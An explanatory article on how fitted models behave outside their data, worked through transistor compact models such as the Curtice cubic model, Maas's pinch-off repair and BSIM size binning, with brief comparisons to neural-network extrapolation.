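# Curve-fitted transistor models and learned AI models outside the data they were fitted to

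## Fitted models and the range of their data

A fitted model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, set so that its outputs match a body of data. Engineers have described transistors with such functions since the 1960s, because circuit designers need to predict how circuits will behave before anyone builds them. A neural network is also a fitted model, since training sets its parameters to match a collection of examples. People use both kinds of model on inputs that the data did not cover, where their outputs depend on more than the data.

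### Transistors and their models

A field-effect transistor, the kind used in modern chips, has three main terminals called the source, the drain and the gate. The gate voltage controls how much current flows between the drain and the source, so the transistor can work as a switch or an amplifier. Engineers describe a transistor by its current-voltage curves. An output curve plots the current against the drain voltage at a fixed gate voltage. A transfer curve plots the current against the gate voltage at a fixed drain voltage, and its slope is called the transconductance.

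Designers test a circuit in a simulator, a program such as SPICE that calculates the voltages and currents throughout the circuit. For every transistor, the program needs a rule that turns voltages into currents. Device physics could supply this rule directly. Pasadas Cantos (2017), in *Modelling of field-effect transistors based on 2D materials targeting high-frequency applications*, describes numerical models that solve coupled differential equations over thousands of small elements of the device, which can take a long time even for a single transistor. A compact model is a set of equations, fast enough for circuit simulation, that gives a device's currents and charges from its voltages. *Development, Demonstration, and Validation of Data-driven Compact Diode Models for Circuit Simulation* (2020) reports that physical simulation is orders of magnitude slower than a compact model.

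Engineers use three kinds of transistor model, including physical and empirical models. A physical model has equations derived from device physics, and its main parameters stand for measurable properties, such as the thickness of an oxide layer. It takes a long time to develop, but within limits it lets an engineer predict what will happen if the factory changes its process. An empirical model uses whatever functions fit the measurements, and its parameters are coefficients and exponents that need not have any physical meaning. It is quick to develop and can describe any technology. However, according to Pasadas Cantos, a curve-fitted expression for the drain current is not reliable at voltages outside the range used to optimise it.

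A table-based model stores measured values instead of a formula for the current, and the simulator interpolates between them. Root (2012), in *Future Device Modeling Trends*, points out that this removes the need to write equations and fit parameters, but someone still has to choose the interpolation rule. Some table models mispredict distortion when the signal is no larger than the gap between neighbouring measurements, because at that scale the result depends far more on the interpolation rule than on the data.

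Most working models mix these approaches. *A Robust, Large-Signal Model for LDMOS RF Power Transistors*, an article in Microwaves & RF by engineers at the transistor manufacturer Ampleon, describes the usual empirical model as physical components governed by non-physical fitting functions. The BSIM models from the University of California, Berkeley, which are standard in chip design, start from physics but also include empirical parameters. *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization* (2026) warns that physics-based equations that miss some of the underlying physics may give the wrong output and lead to a faulty circuit.

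### Fitting, and what the data cover

Parameter extraction means finding a device model's parameter values from measurements. *Survey and Trends in Nonlinear Transistor Modeling Methodologies* (Root, 2010) describes the usual loop: guess starting values, simulate, compare with the measurements, adjust the values, and repeat until the fit is good. The result can depend on the starting guess and may differ from one run to the next. The loop can also stop at a local minimum, a set of values that no small change improves although a better set exists elsewhere.

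Wang, Gzamouranis and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Compact-Model Extraction for SKY130 CMOS at 77 K*, fitted BSIM4, one of the Berkeley models, to 18 transistors of different sizes cooled to 77 kelvin. They used five output curves and six transfer curves from each transistor. An earlier published fit had a mean relative error of 0.275. Adjusting seven parameters cut this to 0.228, and adjusting 43 cut it to 0.204. Although BSIM4's equations come from physics, quite different sets of values can produce similar curves, so Wang and colleagues treat their values as results of a fit and not as measurements of device physics.

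A neural network takes the same idea much further. Root defines it as a mathematical function made of simple nonlinear elements joined by weighted connections, which can fit any nonlinear function of any number of variables. In its plainest form, with inputs *x*ᵢ, the output is

*y* = Σₖ *v*ₖ tanh(Σᵢ *w*ₖᵢ*x*ᵢ),

where the weights *v* and *w* are the parameters, and training is the procedure that fits them. The difference in scale is large. A detailed compact model may have a little over 100 parameters. Wang and colleagues used a network as a fast stand-in for the circuit simulator during their search, and the connections between its four hidden layers alone hold more than three million weights.

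The fitted range of a model is the set of inputs covered by the data used to fit it, which for a learned model is the training data. Extrapolation means using the model on inputs outside that range. The training distribution is the source of a model's training examples, including how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift, a wider term than extrapolation, is any difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use. It can happen entirely inside the fitted range if some kinds of input become more common. For example, the 43-parameter fit to the cryogenic transistors was better over all the scored curves, but the seven-parameter fit was slightly better on the curves taken at high voltage, with an error of 0.074 against 0.076. The ranking would therefore be reversed for a circuit that stays at high voltage, even though its inputs are within the measured range.

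### Why data on a window do not fix the function outside it

A transistor model's parameters depend on the fitting procedure, as the extraction loop and the cryogenic fits show, but it does not automatically follow that the model's success outside its data depends on the procedure too. Introductory accounts of empirical transistor models sometimes draw this conclusion without giving evidence for it. Suppose the model is *y* = *abx* and the data require *ab* = 6. One procedure may return *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and another *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, but the two fitted models agree at every *x*. A least-squares fit of a cubic polynomial to ample data has a single best answer, whichever algorithm computes it, and that answer can still be badly wrong outside the data. The Ampleon engineers make a more careful claim in Microwaves & RF, that performance outside the extraction region depends on both the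 extraction method and the formulas.

The formulas matter because data from a limited range don't determine the function outside it. Suppose *f*(*x*) fits every measurement between *a* and *b*, and a second function equals *f*(*x*) up to *b* and *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *b*)³ beyond it. The second function fits the data equally well, and its two pieces join smoothly at *b*. Depending on *c*, it can differ from *f*(*x*) by any amount at any given point past *b*. Because *c* can be any number, infinitely many functions fit the data equally well, and even more precise measurements between *a* and *b* can't distinguish them.

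That construction looks contrived, but familiar functions behave in nearly the same way. The sine function has a polynomial approximation, its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

*T*(*x*) = *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

| *x* | sin *x* | *T*(*x*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 | 0.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.444 | 0.556 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
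| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 |

On a graph from −π to π, the sine and a polynomial approximation to it look like the same curve. One period further on, the polynomial's values are outside the sine's range of −1 to 1. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) open a general argument about learned models with this example in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. They also trained a small network on the same interval, and it did not continue the sine either.

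Unlike the contrived pair, the sine and its polynomial differ slightly on the window, so perfect measurements would tell them apart. Real measurements are noisy, and Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably they can distinguish two candidate functions. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the functions on the window, σ the size of the noise and *n* the number of measurements. No test based on those measurements can be guaranteed to pick the true function with a probability above Φ(√*n* ε/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1, the limit is about 53 percent for 100 measurements and about 77 percent for 10,000. With very little noise or very many measurements, the limit approaches 100 percent and the theorem becomes uninformative.

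The usual methods of choosing a description of the input can still go wrong. In 300 trials on data from a sine function, Aguilar and colleagues compared ways of choosing among a periodic description, two polynomials and the raw input. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and scores the candidates on it, chose the periodic description 81 percent of the time and a polynomial the rest of the time. The held-back points came from the same range as the other data, so they gave little information about the function outside it. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside that range selected the periodic description every time.

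New data from outside the window can therefore break the tie, and so can a physical law. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and the relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Aguilar and colleagues fitted that line to 1,881 known planets orbiting closer than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then tested it on 481 planets further out. The error was 4.2 percent inside the fitted range and 3.8 percent outside. A neural network given the same quantities without the logarithms had an error of 6.9 percent inside and 79 percent outside, and supplying the logarithms only reduced the error outside to 61 percent. The straight line succeeded because both its variables and its form matched the law.

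Transistors have symmetries and known limits that can be used in the same way. If a transistor is built the same way at both ends, exchanging source and drain only reverses the current, so a modeller can work out its behaviour at negative drain-source voltages from measurements at positive ones. Root notes that neural-network models can have this symmetry built in, which matters in mixer circuits, where the drain-source voltage crosses zero during operation. A modeller can also use the pinch-off voltage, where the transistor's channel closes and the current should fall to almost nothing, by choosing a formula that goes to zero there and stays at zero.

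All such information has to be right, and a good fit is weak evidence that it is. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on an artificial periodic function of several variables, using input features whose frequency was wrong by 10 percent. Its error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of a network with the correct frequency, but outside the range its error was about 30 times higher.

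### Why circuit design leaves the fitted range

Large signals are one reason designers cannot always keep to the measured voltages. Engineers traditionally fit a model to measurements at steady voltages and to the response to small signals around them, but a power amplifier drives its transistor with much larger signals. Root shows one gallium arsenide transistor whose voltage and current, under a large microwave signal, go well beyond the region that steady measurements can reach. The transistor can withstand this because it spends less than a nanosecond of each cycle there, whereas holding it at the same voltages for a steady measurement could degrade it. Faster instruments can now measure part of this region, which widens the range of data available for fitting.

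Size is another reason, because a chip designer chooses the length and width of each transistor and no manufacturer measures every combination. A purely empirical model needs new parameters for each geometry, so it can't predict how an unmeasured size will behave unless someone adds a scaling rule. BSIM4 does take length and width as inputs, but Wang and colleagues used all 18 of their transistor sizes in the cryogenic fitting, so their errors don't show how accurate the model is at other sizes.

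The simulator's own arithmetic can also take a model outside its data. The simulator finds a circuit's voltages by Newton's method. It starts from a guess, replaces each device's curve with a straight line at that guess, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats from the new voltages. A straight line approximates a steep curve poorly, so the intermediate guesses can land far from anything physical, and a model with a misleading slope can push them further off. Coram (2014), a modeller at the chipmaker Analog Devices, writes in the tutorial *Writing your first Verilog-A compact model* that "crazy voltages are almost guaranteed" and advises testing every model outside its measurements as well as within them. Wang and Roychowdhury (2016) say in *Well-Posed Models of Memristive Devices* that a model should return a value even at a million volts, where a real device would burn up. SPICE-like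 simulators have long required a unique, smoothly varying output at every voltage.

These uses require different levels of accuracy. The current at a trial voltage doesn't have to be right, because in a well-designed circuit the simulator should end at reasonable voltages and discard its earlier guesses. The model only needs to return a finite, smooth value that steers the search back, and an engineer can build this in without any data from that region. Root describes neural-network transistor models built this way, with the network inside the measured region and a separate extrapolation rule outside it. Large signals and new transistor sizes are harder to handle, because the designer will act on the model's output.

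## The Curtice model: a cubic polynomial beyond its calibration range

In the early 1980s, engineers still designed microwave power amplifiers with gallium arsenide transistors largely by trial and measurement. Curtice and Ettenberg (1985), in *N-FET, a New Software Tool for Large-Signal GaAs FET Circuit Design*, aimed to do some of that work on a computer. A detailed physical simulation of one transistor in a simple circuit had to run overnight on a minicomputer, so they wrote a short empirical formula for the current instead. This formula, which engineers usually call the Curtice model, fits measured curves well but can be badly wrong a short way outside the measured range.

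### The equation and why it fits

Most circuit simulators use the equation in the form that Maas, in *Fixing the Curtice FET Model*, gives almost two decades later:

*I* = (*A*₀ + *A*₁*V*₁ + *A*₂*V*₁² + *A*₃*V*₁³) × tanh(γ*U*) × (1 + λ*U*)

Here *I* is the drain current, *U* is the drain voltage and *V*₁ is the gate voltage with a small correction. Curtice and Ettenberg's original equation does not include the last factor. They accounted for the same effect with a separate resistance.

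The hyperbolic tangent describes how the current depends on the drain voltage. The function rises in proportion to *U* at first and then levels off at 1, much like a measured output curve, which climbs steeply, bends at a "knee" and then runs nearly flat. Maas says the function is used simply because real curves look like it. The constant γ sets the position of the knee, and λ sets the slope of the flat part. Because the model uses one value of γ for all gate voltages, it can't match the knee of every output curve. Maas advises fitting the curve that matters most for the intended circuit. For a power amplifier, that is the curve at the highest gate voltage, because its knee affects the calculated output power.

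The correction to the gate voltage *V* is

*V*₁ = *V* × [1 + β(*U*₀ − *U*)],

where *U*₀ is the drain voltage at which the modeller found the coefficients. It is there because the pinch-off voltage moves as the drain voltage rises. If β is 0.05 per volt and the drain is 4 V above *U*₀, then *V*₁ is 0.8*V*, and a transistor that closes at −1.4 V at the original drain voltage now needs −1.75 V. (The full equation also delays the gate voltage slightly, which makes no difference at steady voltages.)

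The remaining part of the model is a cubic polynomial in the gate voltage. Curtice and Ettenberg found that a cubic was more accurate than the quadratic engineers had often assumed, which real devices often did not follow. A cubic is easy to fit because a low-degree polynomial closely approximates any smooth curve over a short enough interval. The current is also linear in the four coefficients, so with the other constants fixed, a least-squares fit requires only solving four linear equations. It needs no starting guess and can't get stuck in a local minimum. Evaluating a polynomial also takes little computation, which is why Parker and Skellern (1990), in *An Improved FET Model for Computer Simulators*, also chose one with only integer powers.

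### A transistor that turns back on

This kind of transistor conducts fully when the gate is at 0 V, and a negative gate voltage narrows the channel until it closes. Maas gives an example with a pinch-off voltage of −1.4 V and these coefficients, in amperes and volts:

*A*₀ = 0.08, *A*₁ = 0.06756, *A*₂ = 0.00612, *A*₃ = −0.00383

With the drain factors set to 1 and β set to 0, the polynomial gives 80 mA at 0 V and 22.4 mA at −1.0 V. At pinch-off, where the current should be almost zero, it gives 7.9 mA (Maas's text gives 10 mA). It reaches zero at −2.0 V and then rises again, to 9.2 mA at −2.5 V and 35.8 mA at −3.0 V. A designer who drives the gate further negative to make sure the transistor is off would therefore turn the modelled transistor back on, to nearly half its full current at −3.0 V.

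The cubic term is responsible because it grows with the cube of the voltage, from 3.8 mA at −1.0 V to 103 mA at −3.0 V. Its sign determines the direction of the error. Another of Maas's examples has *A*₀ = 0.022, *A*₁ = 0.046, *A*₂ = 0.037 and *A*₃ = 0.030, with pinch-off at −0.6 V. At −1.0 V its polynomial gives −17 mA, so the modelled transistor would conduct backwards. The hyperbolic tangent avoids this problem at high drain voltages because it can't exceed 1, whatever data the model was fitted to.

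### Why cutting the current off is not enough

No cubic can stay at zero over a range of voltages unless all its coefficients are zero. Almost every simulator therefore lets the user enter a pinch-off voltage and returns zero current below it. This stops the transistor from turning back on, but in the −1.4 V example it makes the current drop suddenly from 7.9 mA to zero.

The transconductance jumps as well. With the drain factors at 1, it is the slope of the polynomial:

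*A*₁ + 2*A*₂*V* + 3*A*₃*V*²

The transconductance is 27.9 millisiemens (mS), or 27.9 mA per volt, at −1.4 V and zero just below that voltage. If a designer set the gate at the edge of pinch-off, the modeled transistor would still amplify, but a real one would not. Curtice and Ettenberg pointed out this weakness themselves, writing that with a cubic, the pinch-off voltage may make either the current or the transconductance zero, "but not both".

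A quadratic can avoid this. Roychowdhury (2013), in *Dealing with Common Numerical Issues in Compact Models*, uses the example of the Schichman-Hodges model, an early model of silicon transistors. Its saturated current is proportional to (*V* − *V*ₜ)², where *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. The current and its slope both reach zero at *V*ₜ, so cutting the current off there leaves no jump in the transconductance.

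The jump matters to the simulator because the straight lines in Newton's method take their slopes from the model. For an equation *F*(*V*) = 0, the next guess after *V* is

*V* − *F*(*V*)/*F*′(*V*),

where *F*′ is the slope of *F*. If the slope changes little between guesses, each new guess is usually much better than the last.

Consider the example transistor with its gate held at −1.0 V and a 100-ohm resistor between its source and ground. The current raises the source by 100 × *I* volts, so the gate voltage measured from the source must satisfy

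*F*(*V*) = *V* + 1.0 + 100 × *I*(*V*) = 0.

If the simulator starts from −1.0 V, the model gives 22.4 mA and a transconductance of 43.8 mS, and Newton's method moves to −1.416 V. That is below pinch-off, so the current and the transconductance are both zero, and the next step returns to −1.0 V. The simulator will alternate between these two voltages until it reaches its iteration limit.

A better starting guess can't help in this circuit, because the equation has no solution. Just above −1.4 V the model gives 7.9 mA, but the resistor requires 4 mA, and just below −1.4 V the model gives zero current. A real transistor's current passes smoothly through the values in between, so the real circuit has a solution. Curtice and Ettenberg found that their program converged when they moved only part of the way to each new Newton guess, but that can't help here either.

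A jump in the transconductance alone is less serious. If the current were continuous at −1.4 V, this small circuit would converge. But in larger circuits, the estimates on the two sides of the kink can be very different, and Maas warns that a search crossing it can fail. In the −0.6 V example, the current at pinch-off is only 1.2 mA from zero, but the transconductance drops from 34 mS to zero. Maas says a simple circuit using that model would not converge in harmonic-balance analysis, a method that finds a circuit's steady response to a repeating signal.

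Such failures also have causes other than model discontinuities. *Nano-Sim* (2007) describes Newton's method bouncing between two points because its starting guess is too far from the solution, even though the circuit doesn't oscillate. Cadence's *PSpice User Guide* lists both unrealistic circuit descriptions and discontinuous models as usual causes of failure in transient simulations.

### Maas's repair

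Maas begins with three conditions. The current and the transconductance should both be zero at the pinch-off voltage *V*ₚ, and at zero gate voltage the current should equal its measured value, *I*₀. A cubic meets all three if it touches zero at *V*ₚ instead of crossing it:

*I* = *I*₀ × (1 − *V*/*V*ₚ)² × (1 − *V*/*V*z)

Only *V*z, the voltage where the cubic reaches zero again, is left for fitting the shape of the measured curve. Maas finds that setting *V*z a few volts above zero usually gives good results, and that a modeller can do the fit in a spreadsheet.

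This cubic still has a kink in its transconductance at *V*ₚ. Removing the kink requires the slope of the transconductance to be zero there too, which uses up the last free parameter and leaves only *I*₀(1 − *V*/*V*ₚ)³. That cubic is smooth at pinch-off but nearly useless in the middle of its range. In the −1.4 V example, it gives 10 mA at −0.7 V, where the original polynomial gives 37 mA.

Maas therefore changes the voltage that goes into the polynomial. Above pinch-off the polynomial receives almost the true gate voltage, and below it the input levels off close to *V*ₚ. A function that does this is

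*V*ₓ = *V*ₚ + ½[(*V* − *V*ₚ) + √((*V* − *V*ₚ)² + δ)].

If δ is zero, the limit is abrupt and the kink returns. A larger δ spreads the change over a wider range of voltages. Maas set δ to 0.0025 × *V*ₚ² in Microwave Office, a simulator from Maas's employer, Applied Wave Research. In the example, δ is 0.0049 V², and the change takes place over roughly a tenth of a volt on either side of pinch-off. Roychowdhury teaches a more general version, which replaces an if-condition with a smooth weight that blends two formulas.

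The smooth limit alone would make the model worse. The input levels off near −1.4 V, where the original polynomial gives 7.9 mA, so the transistor would never turn off. Maas corrects the coefficients by subtracting a straight line that equals the error at *V*ₚ and falls to zero at a chosen higher voltage, usually 0 V. In the example, this changes only *A*₁, from 0.06756 to about 0.07322. The corrected polynomial is zero at −1.4 V and still gives 80 mA at 0 V.

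The table shows the current in milliamperes for the cubic alone, the cubic with a cut-off at pinch-off, and the repaired model using the function above.

| Gate voltage | Cubic alone | With cut-off | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| −0.5 V | 48.2 | 48.2 | 45.5 |
| −1.0 V | 22.4 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| −1.4 V | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| −2.0 V | 0.0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −2.5 V | 9.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
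| −3.0 V | 35.8 | 0 | 0.03 |

The transconductance of the repaired model falls smoothly, from 49 mS at −1.0 V to 18 mS at −1.4 V and 0.1 mS at −2.0 V. Neither the transconductance nor the current is exactly zero at pinch-off, so the repair meets the original conditions only approximately. Maas regards the gradual pinch-off as an improvement, since real transistors behave the same way. With the repaired model, the circuit with the 100-ohm resistor has a solution. Starting again from −1.0 V, Newton's method moves to −1.285 V, then −1.321 V, and converges at −1.323 V.

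### What the repair gives up

The repair may make the model less accurate at some voltages. Maas says it changes the current by only about 3 mA at voltages above −1 V. That is correct near −0.5 V, but at −1.0 V the current falls by 5.5 mA, a quarter of its original value. If the cubic matched the measurements there, the repaired model no longer does. Maas describes a similar trade-off for users of the unrepaired model, who must choose between parameters that match the whole measured curve and parameters that make the model behave properly at pinch-off.

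At the resistor circuit's solution of −1.323 V, the repaired model gives about 3.2 mA and the original polynomial gives 10.2 mA. The original is probably too high, because it is still well above zero at pinch-off, but Maas does not give the measurements needed to tell how far off either value is. The simulator would report the 3.2 mA without indicating any problem.

In a reply published with Maas's article, Curtice accepted the main point and wrote that the fundamental problem had always been that the polynomial is "not well behaved outside of the calibration range". Curtice's later versions include extra code for voltages near and below pinch-off and for the maximum channel current. Curtice attributed most of the convergence failures he had seen to treating pinch-off as a constant, when it depends on the drain voltage in both the model and the device. Maas's method can allow for this if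 the simulator applies the limit to the corrected voltage *V*₁ rather than to the gate voltage itself.

### Why engineers kept using it

Maas also says that the model "usually works surprisingly well" despite its flaw, and that with well-chosen parameters it is unlikely to fail at reasonable power levels. The −1.4 V example supports this. Its polynomial crosses zero at −2.0 V, −1.9 V and 5.5 V, which is almost the pattern Maas recommends for a transistor that pinches off at about −1.95 V. With the cut-off there, the current would jump by less than 0.1 mA and the transconductance would hardly jump at all. The problem arises because the example combines these coefficients with a pinch-off voltage of −1.4 V.

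The model also worked for the purpose Curtice and Ettenberg designed it for. They measured which loads gave an RCA transistor a particular output power at 12 GHz, and the calculated loads agreed well with the measurements. The predicted gain was about 2.5 decibels too high, which they attributed partly to losses in their measuring equipment. They also fitted the model's current formula to the steady currents from a detailed physical simulation, then compared the two. The output powers at the signal frequency agreed closely, and the empirical model needed about one three-hundredth of the computing time. This was a fair test of whether a model fitted to steady currents could predict large-signal behavior, but it could not show whether the physical simulation was right.

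Other companies built the model into their tools. Agilent's *High-Frequency FET (Curtice) Models* documents commercial software that measures a transistor and extracts the model's parameters, and its example procedures use the cubic version. Curtice thought that the model had lasted because it was simple, and that some more accurate models were used less because they were extremely complex.

### Well-behaved and accurate extrapolation

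Below pinch-off, the repaired model's current is small and smooth, and it shrinks as the gate goes further negative, but these properties don't make it accurate. The 0.07 mA at −2.0 V depends on δ, which Maas chose to give a smooth curve without making pinch-off too soft. Doubling δ would roughly double the current. Far below pinch-off, the modelled current halves each time the distance from pinch-off doubles, whereas in a real transistor it typically falls exponentially until leakage dominates. An engineer who used the model to estimate how much current an amplifier draws when switched off would get a plausible number that isn't based on any measurement.

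In *Practical modeling for circuit simulation*, McAndrew (1998) treats accuracy and numerical behaviour as separate requirements, and they sometimes conflict. For example, a standard formula for the capacitance of a semiconductor junction becomes infinite at a certain forward voltage. McAndrew (2014) explains that SPICE normally continues the curve as a straight line starting below that voltage, while some models make it level off. The real capacitance peaks and then falls smoothly to zero, but a model that reproduces this can cause convergence problems. The inaccurate extension does little harm here because another kind of stored charge grows exponentially with voltage and soon outweighs the error.

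Formulas from device physics also need this kind of correction. The current through a diode grows exponentially with voltage, by a factor of about e⁴⁰ per volt in Roychowdhury's example. At 20 V that factor is e⁸⁰⁰, which is too large for a computer's ordinary number format. Roychowdhury recommends switching to linear growth beyond some voltage. The modified formula still predicts the wrong current, because in a real circuit something else, such as wiring resistance, would limit the current first.

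An error like this is harmless at a trial voltage the simulator will discard. But a power amplifier's signal may take the gate below pinch-off in every cycle, and then the modelled current there is part of the final result. An error of 0.07 mA hardly changes the output power of an 80 mA transistor, but the shape of the curve near pinch-off can affect distortion, the unwanted frequencies that an amplifier adds to a signal.

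A modeller can check smoothness without measurements. This allowed the industry to write shared tests for it later, and it allows modellers to give a neural network a smooth continuation outside its data. Smoothness is still required of new models. *PRISM-UDE* (2026), which derives a formula for 3-nanometre transistors, replaces the absolute-value function with a version that has no corner at zero. Accuracy near pinch-off requires measurements there and a formula that can fit them. A 2004 article in High Frequency Electronics describes a later model that Curtice helped develop for a different kind of power transistor. The model uses equations by Fager and colleagues that divide the current curve into four regions, including one below threshold, and add parameters for a region just above threshold that most earlier models had skipped. These equations match measured distortion better.

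## Choosing a standard MOSFET model: size bins, physical scaling and shared tests

Engineers have to refit Curtice's model for every new transistor. That is impractical for ordinary chips, whose silicon MOSFETs (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors) come in many sizes that nobody has measured. In a MOSFET, a thin oxide layer separates the gate from the channel. The chip's designer, its manufacturer and the simulator's developer are often separate companies that all need the same equations. In the 1990s the industry had to work out how to extend a model from measured sizes to unmeasured ones, and how to decide which model was good enough to share.

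### From BSIM1 to BSIM3

Berkeley published BSIM1 in 1987 and BSIM2 a few years later. Both were semi-empirical models that started from a physical equation for the current but used polynomials and fitted coefficients for many effects in small transistors. BSIM1 accounted for transistor size mainly through fitted coefficients that multiplied 1/length and 1/width.

BSIM3 put size and manufacturing properties into the equations themselves. UC Berkeley's *BSIM3v3 Manual* (1996) lists length, width, oxide thickness, junction depth and doping (the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon) among the built-in dependencies, and claims accuracy over a wide range of sizes "for present as well as future technologies". An example shows how a physical equation can support such a claim. A MOSFET has a fourth terminal, the body, which is the silicon beneath the channel. The threshold voltage shifts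 when the body voltage changes, and the size of the shift is proportional to

γ = √(2*q*ε*N*) / *C*,

where *q* is the charge of an electron, ε the permittivity of silicon, *N* the doping and *C* the capacitance of the oxide per unit area. If the factory makes the oxide 10 percent thinner, *C* rises by 11 percent and γ falls by 10 percent. An engineer can work this out before anyone has made such a transistor.

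Many of BSIM3's coefficients still come from fitting. In a short transistor the source and drain weaken the gate's control and the threshold voltage drops. Liu, Jin and colleagues (1999), in *BSIM3v3.2.2 MOSFET Model Users’ Manual*, derive the drop from a simplified form of Poisson's equation, which relates voltage to electric charge. They find that it is proportional to

exp(−*L*/2*l*) + 2 exp(−*L*/*l*),

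where *L* is the transistor's length and *l* is a characteristic length that depends on the oxide thickness and the doping. To make the formula fit different factories' transistors, they then multiply the whole expression by one fitted parameter and *L*/*l* by another. They argue that the physics stays the same because the formula keeps its form. That is true of its shape, but the characteristic length is no longer a prediction. Setting the second parameter to 1.25 has the same effect as changing *l* from 0.05 to 0.04 micrometres (µm).

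### How a size bin works

Binning means fitting separate parameter sets to separate ranges of length and width. Within one bin, BSIM3 lets a parameter *P* vary with size as

*P* = *P*₀ + *P*₁/*L* + *P*₂/*W* + *P*₃/(*L* × *W*),

where *W* is the width. Liu and colleagues give an example for the highest velocity that electrons reach in the channel. For a transistor 0.5 µm long and 10 µm wide, their coefficients give 100,000 + 10,000/0.5 + 20,000/10 + 30,000/5, or 128,000 metres per second.

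Four transistors at the corners of the bin determine the formula's four coefficients. At a fixed length, the formula is a straight line in 1/*W*, so the two corner transistors of that length determine the line. The other two determine a second line, and the formula interpolates between the lines in 1/*L*. The engineer fits each corner transistor separately, and the formula then reproduces all four values of *P* exactly, even if one of them is wrong. The error at the corners is zero because there are four equations for four unknowns, so it is not evidence that the formula is accurate at sizes in between.

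Consider an invented bin that runs from 0.2 to 1.0 µm in length, and leave width aside. The transistor at 1.0 µm has a threshold of 0.50 V and the one at 0.2 µm has a threshold of 0.46 V. The two equations are

*P*₀ + *P*₁ = 0.50 and *P*₀ + 5*P*₁ = 0.46,

which give *P*₁ = −0.01 and *P*₀ = 0.51. At 0.1 µm, the formula therefore gives 0.51 − 0.10 = 0.41 V, whatever the real transistor does at that length. The exponential expression from BSIM3 can match the same two measurements, and the table shows the result for two characteristic lengths.

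| Length | Bin formula | Exponential, *l* = 0.05 µm | Exponential, *l* = 0.04 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 µm | 0.500 V | 0.500 V | 0.500 V |
| 0.5 µm | 0.490 V | 0.498 V | 0.499 V |
| 0.2 µm | 0.460 V | 0.460 V | 0.460 V |
| 0.1 µm | 0.410 V | 0.351 V | 0.311 V |

The predictions at 0.1 µm differ by up to 0.1 V. Below threshold, a MOSFET's current changes by roughly a factor of ten for every 0.1 V, so the predicted leakage would differ by up to about tenfold. Using the physical formula still requires knowing *l* or measuring a third short transistor to fit it. Real thresholds can also rise before they fall as transistors get shorter. Some factories add extra doping near the source and drain, which raises the threshold in shorter transistors, and Liu and colleagues include a separate term for this increase. If the peak lay between the two corners of a bin, the bin formula would miss it.

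Another error can arise when different parameter values describe the same curve, as in the earlier model *y* = *abx*. Suppose an engineer found *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 for one corner transistor, and *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 for another that behaves identically. Halfway between them, the bin would use *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 4.5, whose product is 6.75 instead of 6, so the model would be off by 12.5 percent there despite being exact at both corners. A consistent fitting procedure makes this less likely. In *PSP 101.0*, the manual for a later MOSFET model, Gildenblat, Li and colleagues (2006) suggest starting the fit for each short transistor from the values for the next longer one, and they hold several parameters fixed.

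### Borders and declared limits

Neighbouring bins share two corner transistors. These determine the straight line in 1/*W* (or 1/*L*) that each parameter follows along the border, so both bins give the same values everywhere on it, though the slope may change across it. If engineers instead fit each bin separately to several transistors, the values can jump at the border because the two fits need not agree there. If one bin gives a threshold voltage of 0.46 V at the border and its neighbour gives 0.47 V, making the transistor a nanometre longer, enough to cross the border, would change its predicted leakage by about a quarter.

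*Method and apparatus for modeling devices having different geometries*, a patent on mixing bins with physical models, states that such jumps complicate statistical studies of a circuit and can stop a simulation from converging. A statistical study varies each transistor's size at random, so the size may cross a border between bins. It is less clear why the jumps would prevent convergence, because a transistor's size stays fixed while Newton's method searches for the voltages. A program that automatically adjusts sizes to improve a circuit seems more likely to have trouble.

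Physical size rules can also cause jumps if engineers use them inside bins, so Gildenblat and colleagues wrote simpler rules for use there, based on first-order approximations of the physical ones. For example, the rule for a parameter that grows with width and shrinks with length uses *W* and 1/*L* instead of 1/*W* and 1/*L*.

Each BSIM3 parameter set can include the smallest and largest length and width it covers. Simulators use these limits to pick a bin for each transistor, and usually stop with an error if no bin fits. With limits of 0.2 and 1.0 µm, the designer in the example would get an error at 0.1 µm instead of 0.41 V. This is an unusually clear way to state a fitted model's range. However, the limits describe a rectangle of allowed sizes, and the factory may have measured only its corners.

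### Bins or one physical parameter set

Bins can be very accurate if there are enough of them. Gildenblat and colleagues say their physical rules describe the whole size range well, but they recommend considering bins for manufacturing processes still under development, where more flexible rules are sometimes useful.

Binning requires many measurements and coefficients. A four-by-four grid of bins has 25 corner transistors to measure. If 100 parameters vary with size, the 16 bins need 6,400 coefficients. These coefficients have no physical meaning that an engineer could use to predict the effect of a thinner oxide.

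A single physical parameter set has no borders between size bins, needs fewer numbers and lets the data from one transistor constrain the predictions for others. Liu and colleagues warn that fitting all the parameters to one transistor will describe it very well but not transistors of other sizes. They recommend fitting a group, even though the fit to each member may be slightly worse. Their group consists of one large transistor, a row of wide transistors with different lengths and a row of long transistors with different widths. A transistor that is both short and narrow belongs to neither row. The data include its length and its width but not the combination, so the prediction depends on the model's equations.

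The disadvantage, according to the patent, is that accuracy is sometimes unsatisfactory when one set of equations has to cover both large transistors and those shorter than 0.1 µm or narrower than 0.13 µm. As a compromise, the patent proposes fitting a separate physical set to each of several large regions and using bins only to join them, with coefficients that match the physical sets on both sides. One version divides only the range of widths, because many MOSFET models handle changes in length better than changes in width.

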